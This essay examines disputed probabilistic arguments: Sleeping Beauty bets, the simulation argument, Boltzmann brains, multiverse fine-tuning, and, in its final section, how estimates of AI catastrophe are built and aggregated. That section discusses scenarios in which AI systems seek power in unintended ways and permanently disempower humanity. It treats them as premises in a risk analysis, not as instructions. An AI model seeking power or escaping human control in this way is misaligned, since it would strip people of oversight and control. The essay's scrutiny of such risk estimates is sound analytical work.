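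*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 as the probability of heads by arguing that waking could lower it only if Beauty were not certain to wake after heads, and the set-up makes her certain to wake. Thirders can reply that she learns something more specific, that she is awake today. If today is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday, the chance that she would be awake today is 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 1/3. But this reply treats today as a random draw from the two days, which is the sort of assumption in dispute.

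Philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey, about 430 philosophers gave a view on the problem. Of these, 28% accepted or leaned towards 1/3, 19% towards 1/2, and 53% gave some other response.

### What bets can and can't show

Betting arguments are supposed to break this deadlock by showing that one side would lose money. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) describes a set of bets that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. Beauty can bet $15 on tails before she goes to sleep and $10 on heads each time she wakes, all at even odds. Each bet also pays a few cents extra if she wins, so a halfer who considers the bets one at a time will accept them all. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way, she ends up about $5 poorer.

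A halfer can avoid this loss without changing her probability if she notices that accepting the bet when she wakes means accepting it at every waking. She then expects an even chance of winning $10 once or losing $10 twice, so she refuses. Halfers who ignore how many times they will bet do lose money, but this doesn't show that 1/2 is wrong.

Abramowitz objects that the argument also ignores how much of her money Beauty is risking. He calculates that she should bet a third of her money on tails at each waking if she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many experiments. She gets this answer whether she plans ahead using a probability of 1/2 for heads in each experiment or decides on waking using a probability of 1/3 for heads, so her stake doesn't show which probability is right.

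He also proves that thirders who judge each bet separately by its effect on growth are safe from such traps, but halfers who do so are not. This makes 1/3 a convenient number for evaluating one bet at a time. A halfer can still say that this convenience concerns how to bet rather than what to believe.

### A gap in the simulation argument

In 2003 Bostrom published the simulation argument, which also depends on counting observers. It says that at least one of three things is true, as Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, later restated:

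- Almost all civilisations like ours die out before they have the technology to simulate conscious people.
- Almost none of the civilisations that reach this stage want to run many simulations of their ancestors.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

According to the argument, if the first two are false, simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else, so anyone who can't tell whether they are simulated almost certainly is. The argument doesn't establish which of the three is true. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20%.

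The simulation argument drew several published replies, but no one noticed the mathematical gap in it until Bostrom and Kulczycki described it in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). Bostrom had calculated the share of people who are simulated as pn / (pn + 1), where p is the share of civilisations that reach the advanced stage and n is the average number of simulations each of these runs. This assumes that a simulated history contains as many people, on average, as a real one. A simulation covers only the time before a civilisation reached the advanced stage, and that time might be unusually short in the civilisations that run simulations.

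Suppose there are 100 civilisations. In each of the first 99, 100 billion people live before the advanced stage, and the civilisation then simulates its history 1,000 times. The last civilisation never reaches that stage, but a billion billion people live in it before it dies out. The formula puts the share of people who are simulated at 99.9%, but the true share is about 1%, because the last civilisation contains almost everybody. So nearly every civilisation reaches the advanced stage and runs many simulations, yet hardly anyone is simulated, and all three claims are false.

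Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two patches. One adds the premise that civilisations that never run many simulations are not astronomically more populous than those that do. They give a factor of a million as an example of a safe limit. The premise seems modest, and it excludes the case above, where the factor is 10 million.

The other patch narrows the reference class to people with a particular place in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest in time to the invention of a certain computer chip. Each history has only one such person, so in the case above there would be 99,000 of them in simulations and at most 100 outside. Someone in that position would almost certainly be simulated, however many people lived at other times. This patch relies on the assumption that people should compare themselves only with others in the same position, and a similar narrowing would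 stop the doomsday argument.

Wehr (2017) tried to write both patched versions of the argument in formal logic and found serious errors in each. He corrected them, but argues that both versions are much less impressive than they first appeared, partly because vague words for large and small amounts had made the conclusion sound stronger than it was. Formal checks like this one found gaps that commentators had missed, but they could not show that the argument's premises were true. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, objects that the argument relies on an unjustified selective scepticism, in which someone doubts that the observed world is real but still trusts what it seems to show about computers.

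### Conclusions that undermine their own evidence

A similar worry arises in cosmology. In some models, the universe lasts so long that random motion occasionally assembles matter into a conscious brain with false memories of an ordinary life. Cosmologists call these Boltzmann brains, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Each would last only briefly, but over enough time they would vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and some would have exactly the memories you have now.

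The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), thinks we can't reject such a model just because it seems obvious that we are not Boltzmann brains. Someone might look around, see a stable world, and check again a few seconds later, but in such a universe almost all observers who remember doing this would also be random fluctuations.

Carroll asks instead whether anyone could have good reason to believe the model. People would believe it because of what they know about physics, but if it were true, they would probably be random fluctuations, and their knowledge of physics would be random too. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable and gives it a starting probability of zero or nearly zero. He accepts that the theory could still be true, so the check shows at most that people shouldn't rely on it, not that the universe has no Boltzmann brains.

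In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that even the instability is an illusion. He imagines someone who takes a pill from a bottle that should contain aspirin, then reads on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If the label is right, the reader's impression of it can't be trusted, so it seems nobody could reasonably believe the label.

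The reader can reach a stable conclusion by using Bayes' rule to compare how likely the experience was on each hypothesis. Suppose the reader was certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could produce the experience of seeing such a label. Then the experience proves that the pill was Labelscramble, even though the reader's eyes are unreliable. Now suppose instead that the drug makes people see 100 random characters, and that mislabelled bottles carry the name of some real drug. Seeing a clear description of Labelscramble is then strong evidence against having taken it, because the drug would almost always produce gibberish.

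Page (2017) argues in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject theories dominated by Boltzmann brains, without a special rule about instability. Elga explains how this could work. Boltzmann brains probably have a far wider range of experiences than humans do, most of them chaotic. So an orderly experience like yours is much more likely if you are an ordinary human in a universe without Boltzmann brains.

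Elga acknowledges that this reply relies on something like the self-sampling assumption. Carroll notes that the self-indication assumption would greatly favour theories with many Boltzmann brains because they contain so many observers, and this would cancel the usual case against those theories. Elga's analysis is good evidence that a theory can cast doubt on its own evidence without being incoherent, but how probable the theory is still depends on how we count observers.

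Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether Boltzmann brains count against a model of the universe. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) calls them an obvious obstacle to the simplest version of a model in which the universe keeps returning to earlier states. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a model should not be judged by its number of Boltzmann brains, because with suitable starting probabilities, even people who know that the universe is full of them will consider themselves ordinary observers. *Realism about the external world* (2026), a collaboration between researchers who disagree, leaves open whether there is any probability that people should assign to being a Boltzmann brain.

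## Does a universe fit for life point to many universes?

Some people take the fact that anyone was born at all as evidence that many other universes exist. Their argument is related to the doomsday argument, which starts from when a person was born. Supporters and critics of the many-universes argument agree about almost all of the arithmetic but disagree about what the evidence is, and their dispute has exposed hidden premises on both sides.

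### From the constants of nature to many universes

Barnes (2011), in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, extends the claim of fine-tuning beyond the constants of nature to the possible physical laws and starting conditions. One example of fine-tuning involves quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. A proton contains two up quarks and one down quark, while a neutron contains one up quark and two of the slightly heavier down quarks. Friederich (2019), in *A New Fine-Tuning Argument for the Multiverse*, explains that small changes in this difference in mass would undermine the stability of protons and neutrons, leaving a much simpler universe in which other particles dominate. Some physicists question particular examples, but philosophers in the dispute mostly assume that at least some constants are fine-tuned.

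The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four reactions. People can accept fine-tuning as luck, expect better physics to remove it, credit a designer, or infer a multiverse, which is a collection of universes with different conditions. The inference to a multiverse goes like this:

1. The constants could have had a wide range of values, and only a tiny part of that range permits life.
2. So if there is only one universe and chance set its constants, it was very unlikely to permit life.
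3. If there are very many universes with different constants, at least one of them probably permits life.
4. Living things can only find themselves in a universe that permits life.
5. There are living things.
6. So there are probably many universes.

The argument also needs a hidden premise, that a multiverse was not extremely improbable to begin with.

Suppose each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permitting life. If there is one universe, the probability that some universe permits life is 0.001. If there are 1,000, it is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 0.63. By Bayes' rule, learning that some universe permits life multiplies by 632 the odds that there are 1,000 universes rather than one. Someone who had put the probability of 1,000 universes at 1% should now put it at about 86%.

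Published figures can be far more extreme than the one in the example. Scientific American's *Our Improbable Existence Is No Evidence for a Multiverse* cites a calculation by the physicist Lee Smolin that puts the chance of life-permitting constants at 1 in 10^229. At those odds, a multiverse would need about 10^229 universes to make life as likely as it is in the example.

### The gambler who saw a double six

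In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking compared this reasoning to a gambler's mistake. A gambler walks into a room just before someone rolls two dice, sees a double six, and concludes that the dice have probably been rolled many times that night. Many rolls make it more likely that a double six will come up at some point, but the roll the gambler saw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six, however many rolls came before it. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy. In the ordinary gambler's fallacy, someone thinks a double six is due because there hasn't been one for a while.

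Hacking objected to the argument when it was used to support a theory of the physicist John Wheeler, in which universes follow one another and each gets new constants at random. He had no objection to using it to support the view that every possible universe exists, because ours is then certain to be among them. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom finds it hard to defend accepting one argument and rejecting the other, because Wheeler's theory also makes a universe like ours practically certain if there are enough successive universes.

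John Leslie and two other authors independently replied in 1988 that Hacking had left out a selection effect. The gambler could have walked in on any roll, but nobody can observe a universe without life. In a closer analogy, the gambler has to wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. If there had been only one roll, the gambler would probably never have got in, so getting in is evidence of many rolls.

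Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, drew the opposite lesson from the selection effect, though he later changed his mind. He argued that we learn nothing from observing a universe that is right for life, because we couldn't have observed one that was wrong for it. By the same reasoning, someone who survives a firing squad has no evidence that the shooters meant to miss. Most people would think the survivor has excellent evidence of that.

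Roger White revived Hacking's charge in 2000 and extended it to every kind of multiverse. He distinguished two statements of the evidence, that some universe permits life and that this universe does. In the example, the probability that some universe permits life is 0.63 with 1,000 universes and 0.001 with one. The probability that this universe does is 0.001 either way, because other universes don't affect its constants. So if our evidence is that this universe permits life, it doesn't support a multiverse.

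White argued that people should use the most specific evidence they have. Suppose he feels sick. That isn't evidence that Adam got drunk last night, because Adam's drinking doesn't make White any more likely to feel sick. It does make it more likely that someone in the room feels sick, but White has the more specific evidence that he is the one who does.

White also answered the selection effect with an example. Jane is one of an unknown number of sleepers, each with a partner who rolls two dice once. Each sleeper wakes only if their own partner rolls a double six. When Jane wakes, she learns nothing about how many other sleepers there are, even though she could not have observed any other result. Her waking would be evidence of many rolls only if anyone's double six could have woken her.

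Bostrom points out an asymmetry in White's position. If "some universe permits life" supports a multiverse, and learning that this universe is ours removes that support, then learning that it is some other universe would have to add support. White can accept this, since finding any other universe would show that ours is not the only one. But he must then assume our universe would have existed whether or not there were others. His story about Jane relies on the same assumption, because she and her partner are there from the start.

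### Could you have lived in another universe?

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, defends the inference with an urn that contains one ball if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each ball is equally likely to be small or large. Someone opens a hole that only a small ball can fit through, and a small ball comes out. The probability of this was 1/2 with one ball and 3/4 with two, so the probability that there are two balls rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the hole had been big enough for either size, the probability of drawing a small ball would have been 1/2 in both cases, and drawing one would not have changed the probability that there are two balls. The small balls represent universes that permit life, the only kind we could have observed.

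Klaas Landsman, in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015), sides with Hacking. He imagines an unknown number of urns, each containing one ball, and an observer who can look in only one particular urn. If the observer finds a small ball there, they learn nothing about how many other urns there are. The physicist Martin Rees compared the multiverse to a clothes shop with so much stock that it's no surprise if a suit fits. Landsman similarly argues that we need to explain why the suit in front of the customer fits.

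Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, traces the disagreement between Bradley and Landsman to whether people should reason as if they could have lived in a different universe. Bradley's urn is a good model if they should, and Landsman's urns are if they shouldn't. White sees no reason to think we would have existed if some other universe had been the one fit for life. Bradley replies that the conditions for a particular person's existence, such as a suitable planet and history, could have occurred in another universe, and that the argument needs only this possibility.

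Bradley also argues that a multiverse gains support even if each person could exist in only one universe, because more universes make it more likely that ours is among them. Suppose a million different universes were possible and equally likely. The chance that ours exists is one in a million if there is one universe and one in a thousand if there are 1,000. This table shows how much each way of stating the evidence raises the odds on 1,000 universes.

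| Evidence | If 1 in 1,000 universes permits life | If every universe permits life |
|---|---|---|
| Some universe permits life | 632 times | No change |
| This universe, which would have existed anyway, permits life | No change | No change |
| This universe, which might not have existed, exists and permits life | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

The last row shows a problem with Bradley's second argument. The support is the same when every universe permits life, so it comes from the existence of our universe alone rather than from fine-tuning. The self-indication assumption similarly treats a person's existence as evidence of many observers. In *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Goff finds it suspicious that people could infer a multiverse without knowing anything about the constants.

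Goff adds that there are infinitely many possible universes and possible people. The probability that any finite number of universes includes a particular one is then zero, so he thinks adding more doesn't help. This argument is less convincing. With a million possible universes, the odds rise by a factor of 1,000, and the factor is the same with a trillion or any larger finite number. It isn't obvious that this increase should disappear when the number of possible universes is infinite.

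The method that Brewer and colleagues applied to the doomsday argument avoids the first of Goff's complaints. In this example, it gives the same results as the first row, a 632-fold rise if life is rare and no change if every universe permits life. But it treats you as a random draw from all the observers in all the universes, which White rejects.

White's side also needs the premise that our universe could have had different constants. Some philosophers have questioned that premise, suggesting that the constants may be part of what makes our universe the one it is, as having three sides is part of what makes a shape a triangle. A universe with other constants would then have been a different universe. More universes would make it more likely that one with these constants exists, and on this view that universe would be ours.

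Goff replies that this defence doesn't fit the multiverse theory physicists discuss most, which combines string theory with the kind of cosmic inflation that keeps producing new universes. On Goff's reading, a random process settles each universe's constants early in its history, so the same universe could have turned out differently. He therefore thinks that supporters of this theory can't use the defence, but his objection doesn't apply to other multiverse theories.

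Cory Juhl, in *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005), agrees that Hacking found a real fallacy but denies that arguments for many universes commit it. According to Goff, Juhl also accepts that his version of the argument does not depend on fine-tuning for life. Like Bradley's second argument, it may support a multiverse, but it would do so even if life could arise easily.

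### Monkeys, doctors and planets

In White's story, Jane existed before anyone rolled the dice, whereas people exist only because their universe had the right constants. Goff removes this difference with a version in which Jane learns that she was conceived by IVF and that the doctor, during a breakdown, rolled two dice and fertilised the egg only because they came up double six. Jane would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors must have done the same. Her situation would be different if her own doctor might have rolled many times for the same egg, but that corresponds to one universe getting many chances, not to many universes.

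In Goff's article for *Scientific American*, the Joker from *Batman* gives a monkey an hour at a typewriter and will kill a sleeping prisoner unless the monkey types some English. The prisoner wakes to find that the monkey has typed "I love how yellow bananas are". The prisoner might suspect a trick, but would hardly conclude that many other monkeys are typing nonsense.

Most people will share these reactions, but so can a supporter of the multiverse, so they don't settle much. Even if Jane uses the weaker evidence that someone was born after a double six, this can multiply the odds that many doctors roll dice by at most 36, and the idea is so improbable that she should still reject it. The prisoner also has a much better explanation, that the Joker is cheating. Goff needs the stronger claim that the evidence gives no support at all, and it's hard to tell by intuition whether a very unlikely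 idea has become slightly less unlikely.

In a 2018 article, Friederich looks for a closer comparison and considers Earth, which also seems fine-tuned for life in its size, its distance from the sun and its chemicals. People rarely find this puzzling, because they know that there are a great many planets and that they could only live on a suitable one. This doesn't show that the inference to many universes is just as good, because astronomers have seen other planets but no other universes. Friederich argues that without those observations, a critic could consistently call Earth's suitability a lucky coincidence and the inference from it to other planets a fallacy.

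The same is true of your ancestors. For 500 million years, every one of them survived long enough to reproduce, and fossils and living animals give us independent evidence that many of their contemporaries did not. Friederich concludes that accepted standards of rationality may not determine whether the inference to a multiverse is a fallacy. That may be right, but failing to find a decisive analogy is only weak evidence that there is no answer.

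### An argument that takes life for granted

In his 2019 article, Friederich tries to avoid the dispute by treating the existence of life as background knowledge instead of evidence. Suppose a constant could have any of 1,000 values. One theory predicts a single universe with the value that physicists measured. Another predicts many universes, spread evenly over all 1,000 values. The measurement had a probability of 1 on the first theory and 1/1,000 on the second, so it favours a single universe by a factor of 1,000.

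Now suppose physicists discover that only ten of the values permit life. Observers in the multiverse could only have found one of those ten, so the probability of the measurement on that theory rises to 1/10. The single-universe theory's advantage shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10. The discovery of fine-tuning therefore strengthens the case for the multiverse, and the argument doesn't assume that other universes make this one more likely to permit life.

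Friederich says that the argument depends on the assumption that the discovery doesn't otherwise change how probable the two theories are. White's supporters have a reason to reject this assumption. Before the discovery, they would have expected any universe in the multiverse to permit life. Afterwards, they would say that this universe had only a 1 in 100 chance of permitting life if the multiverse theory is true. That makes the theory 100 times worse at accounting for the background knowledge, which exactly cancels its gain. The theory doesn't suffer this loss if the relevant fact is that some universe permits life. So the new argument still depends on the choice between "some universe" and "this universe", though less obviously.

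### What people infer from a lucky roll

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Oppenheimer and Benoît Monin tested whether people make a mistake like the one Hacking described. They asked 108 students to imagine walking into a room and seeing a man flip a coin five times, then to guess how many times he had flipped it before. Another 80 students imagined passing a man rolling dice in a casino. Each student saw only one version.

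| What the students imagined seeing | Probability of that result | Average guess at earlier flips or rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 0.031 | 16.2 |
| Three heads and two tails | 0.313 | 8.7 |
| Three sixes on three dice | 0.005 | 34.2 |
| Two sixes on two dice | 0.028 | 10.6 |
| Two sixes and a three on three dice | 0.014 | 3.2 |

The result gives no information about how many flips or rolls came before it, so the averages should not have differed. The last two rows suggest that students judged by how random a result looked. Two sixes and a three with three dice is half as likely as two sixes with two dice, but it looks more ordinary, and students guessed that fewer rolls had come before it.

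In another experiment, 28 people judged two dice rolls, one of three sixes and one of a two, a four and a five. Their guesses averaged 20.4 for the sixes and 12.7 for the other roll, although half of them gave the same answer for both. Oppenheimer and Monin found a similar effect with 15 everyday stories, such as a boy finding either shells or a fish skeleton on a beach. The stories are weaker evidence of a mistake, because someone who goes to the beach often may know where to look.

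Matthews (2010) notes in *The gambler's fallacy in retrospect* that some students may also have misread the question and estimated how many rolls it would take to get such a result. That number really is higher for rarer results. He asked 207 people a question that is harder to misread. The most common answer was that heads and tails were equally likely. Still, people who heard that a coin had landed heads four times in a row tended to think that the flip before the streak was tails, and others were just as likely to expect tails on the next flip.

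These experiments make it plausible that some people find the multiverse argument convincing because they are prone to this mistake, but they can't show that the argument depends on it. Oppenheimer and Monin tested a weaker form of the fallacy, in which people knew there had been earlier flips and only had to guess how many, whereas Hacking and White objected to inferring that other universes exist at all. The students could also have walked in on any result, so the experiments leave out the selection effect that Leslie and Bradley rely on.

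### Probabilities over an infinite range

The argument's first premise is that only a tiny part of the possible range permits life. In 2001, Timothy and Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup objected that this may not make sense as a claim about probability, which is known as the normalisation objection. Suppose a constant could have any positive value, and intervals of equal length are equally probable. There are infinitely many intervals of length 1, so their probabilities add up to infinity if each has the same positive probability, and to zero if each has a probability of zero. Neither total is possible, because probabilities must add up to 1.

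Some theories of probability do allow a uniform distribution over an infinite range, by giving up the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate intervals must add up to the probability of the whole. But every finite interval then has a probability of zero. The argument would therefore be just as strong if gravity could be a billion times stronger without harming life, since that range is also finite, even though hardly anyone would call such a universe fine-tuned.

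The philosopher Robin Collins replies that we need only consider the values for which we can tell whether life is possible. That range is finite because, for example, current theories apply only below certain energies. Leslie had similarly argued that if a bullet hits one of a group of flies on an otherwise bare stretch of wall, it makes sense to ask whether someone aimed, even if flies cover the wall further away.

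Goff accepts Collins's reply, and it does support the limited claim that if the constants are somewhere in this range, they were unlikely to permit life. But the edge of the range reflects what physicists can currently calculate, not what values were possible. A non-uniform distribution also avoids the objection, but the probability then depends on which distribution we choose. Suppose life needs a constant between 1 and 2. If all values from 0 to 1,000 are equally likely, the probability is 0.001. If the constant lies between 0.001 and 1,000 and each power of ten is equally likely, the probability is about 0.05. Under the second distribution, learning that some universe permits life would multiply the odds on 1,000 universes by about 20, instead of 632.

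*The Beginning and the End* (2013) lists infinity as one of five difficulties with these probabilities. The others are which distribution to use, how far each constant can vary, how finely to divide the range, and whether probability applies to a single universe at all. The argument for a designer faces the same difficulties. *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) reports that supporters of that argument think they need only show that the probability is very small, not calculate it. That is reasonable if every plausible set of assumptions gives a tiny probability, but someone has to show that it does. The article gives the probabilistic argument for God a mixed assessment, partly because the probabilities are so hard to determine.

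### Can a theory gain support without tests?

Independent evidence of other universes would make the dispute about the gambler mostly irrelevant, as it has with planets. In some versions of the bubble theory, our universe could have collided with another, and the collision might have left traces that astronomers could detect. But the argument also needs the constants to vary between universes, because more universes with the same constants as ours would not explain why ours is fit for life. String theory may allow about 10^500 different sets of constants, but Goff says there is no empirical reason to think that the constants actually differ from one universe to another.

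Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether a theory can gain support in another way. Suppose scientists have looked hard for a rival that meets the same requirements and haven't found one. One explanation is that few or no rivals exist, and that would make the theory more likely to be right. The three philosophers prove that the failed search raises the theory's probability under certain conditions:

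- People are unsure how many rivals exist.
- With more rivals, the theory is less likely to be right and scientists are less likely to come up empty.
- The failed search affects the theory's probability only through what it suggests about the number of rivals.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.

A failed search for rivals may support a theory only slightly. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many. It has a 0.9 chance of being right if there are none and a 0.1 chance if there are many, so its probability starts at 0.5. If there are many rivals and scientists would find none of them half the time, a failed search raises the theory's probability to 0.63. If the problem is so hard that they would find none 95% of the time, it rises only to 0.51.

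We can't easily tell which case we are in with questions about the origin of the constants, because physicists have no record of solving similar problems. The multiverse also has known rivals in luck, a designer and a deeper physical theory. All three may be poor explanations, but someone has to rule them out before claiming that the search has failed. The argument suits a theory such as string theory better, because physicists can at least say which requirements a rival has to meet.

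In a 2014 article in *Nature*, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected to attempts to excuse a theory from testing because it is elegant or has no good rivals. They thought this would blur the line between science and speculation and damage public trust. They wanted physicists to say what observation would persuade them to give up a theory, and to stop calling the theory scientific if there was none.

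Both sides can be partly right, because evidence can make a theory slightly more probable without making it testable. Ellis and Silk's question also shows how limited the search for collisions is. Traces of a collision would be strong evidence of another universe, but finding none would refute only the theories that predict visible traces. A supporter could always say that the other universes are too far away.

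## How have arguments for an AI catastrophe held up under audit?

Estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of millions, mostly because people disagree about the later steps of the argument. The source of disagreement is easier to see here than in the dispute over other universes, because Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, and many people have since assigned their own. By late 2026, events had also begun to test some of the premises.

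### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to judge the same premises. They worked alone at first, then questioned one another's reasoning and forecast again. The table gives the medians of their final answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Super-forecasters' product so far |
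|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use these systems | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
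| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith was most doubtful about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected fully safe systems to be hard to build, because developers select systems by their behavior and don't directly control the systems' aims. But he also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of ending human control.

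He treated the 5% as a rough estimate, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He also regrouped the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he already knew the result of the six-premise version. He gives two other reasons to doubt his judgement: visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who are involved because they are worried about it.

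The table shows that the superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, but after four premises the products of the two sets of probabilities are nearly equal. The fifth premise then separates the products by a factor of eight. The sixth widens the gap by a further factor of about 2.4, but whether permanent rule by AI would be a catastrophe is partly a moral question, and a good record in forecasting elections is little help in answering it.

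### Why the group's 1% isn't 0.2%

The superforecasters' medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. That can happen even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people judge an argument with two steps. The first gives the steps probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the second gives 0.2 and 0.8, and the third gives 0.2 to both. The median for each step is 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04. But the three people's own products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so their median is 0.16.

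The gap could also come from the multiple-stage fallacy, if forecasters gave some premises probabilities that were too low. To find out, we would need to compare each person's direct estimate of the risk with the product of their own premise probabilities. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He worried that the method gives numbers that are too low, and he may also have been counting catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

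The superforecasters gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070. So some of their optimism about 2070 came from expecting things to happen slowly.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the forecasters' low numbers. Their written arguments didn't persuade him, and their record is less proven on questions about the distant future. But he accepted that if high numbers from them would have made him more worried, low numbers should make him less worried.

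### Does survival take more luck than catastrophe?

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. It lists six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe, so a reader naturally treats survival as the default. Soares thought that many things must go right for humanity to survive. He used three premises instead of six and put the probability of catastrophe above 77%.

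Eli Lifland, another forecaster, made a similar objection by comparing AI to board games, where a good player looks for positions from which winning is nearly assured. For AI, that would be a position in which nobody is going to release a system that takes power. Lifland thought that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether one system would cause a disaster and forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping control, the chance that all of them do is 36%.

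Carlsmith replied that asking whether humanity reaches a good position is too broad, because the answer also depends on human misuse of AI and on dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that his report could have said more about the need for a state in which no developer releases a system that takes over. Lifland answered that one can set those other dangers aside and still ask which states would be stable.

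Carlsmith's argument already allows for some of this. Its fourth premise is that some systems seek power, so one reckless developer out of 20 is enough to make it true. Someone who keeps that in mind should get the same answer from either framing. Lifland argues that people overlook it, which is plausible because people in Bar-Hillel's experiments underestimated the chance of drawing at least one red marble. How much this matters depends on whether developers fail independently. If they all copy the same safety method, and it has a 95% chance of working, the chance that they all keep control is 95%, however many of them there are.

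Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, so the framing accounts for only part of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's. They disagreed mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and how likely people are to stop a failure from spreading.

### What happens when forecasts are mixed

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied the method that Sandberg and colleagues had used on the Fermi paradox. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about premises close to Carlsmith's, but asked them to assume that human-level AI is invented. A computer then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random respondent's answer to each question, and multiplied the answers within each forecast.

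The risk was below 3% in about half of the artificial forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them. When the answers are multiplied together, one low answer makes the product small, however high the others are. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, with a small chance that it is very high.

The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is easy to misread because it is a geometric mean of odds, not an ordinary average. A geometric mean is found by multiplying the odds together and taking a root. A commenter in the online discussion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* pointed out that the ordinary average of the results was 9.65%. The ordinary average is the right one to use for a bet. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 1% and an even chance that it is 49%. A ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens is then worth $25. If we used the geometric mean of the odds, we would put the risk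 at about 9% and price the ticket at $9. Bates answered that no single number mattered much and that the spread of results was the main finding.

Even 9.65% looks low. The survey's average answers multiply to 18.7%, and the product of independent random draws from those answers should have the same average, so something else in the model must have reduced the figure.

Bates admits a more serious weakness, that the method fails if the answers are correlated. They very likely are, since someone who thinks AI will be hard to align tends also to think it will be hard to stop. Suppose one person gives all six premises 0.9 and another gives them all 0.1. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and nearly zero, which average 27%. If a computer instead picks each answer at random from one person or the other, the average falls to 1.6%. Most of these mixed forecasts combine one person's answers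 on some premises with the other's answers on the rest, and neither person believes them.

The estimates are still lopsided without the mixing. The overall estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, each kept whole, have a median of about 3% and an average of about 17%. So Bates was right that a typical estimate can be much lower than the average. But this spread reflects the opinions of a few people who agreed to write reviews, and it doesn't measure how likely the world is to be a safe one.

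### Five ways to escape

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five ways humanity might survive.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that none has worked so far |
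|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods of alignment | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge. He said that he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier escapes had failed, and that failing to multiply the probabilities is also a mistake. He also called a 2.6% chance of extinction insane and wanted the world to do much more about it.

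Harms answered that calling a number conditional doesn't make it conditional. Bentham's Bulldog had defended some of his numbers by taking an "outside view" of each step, a general sense of how uncertain such things are. Harms showed that this method can also overestimate the risk. Someone who has learned nothing about AI could divide the next century into years, give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each one, and conclude that the chance of extinction is 63%.

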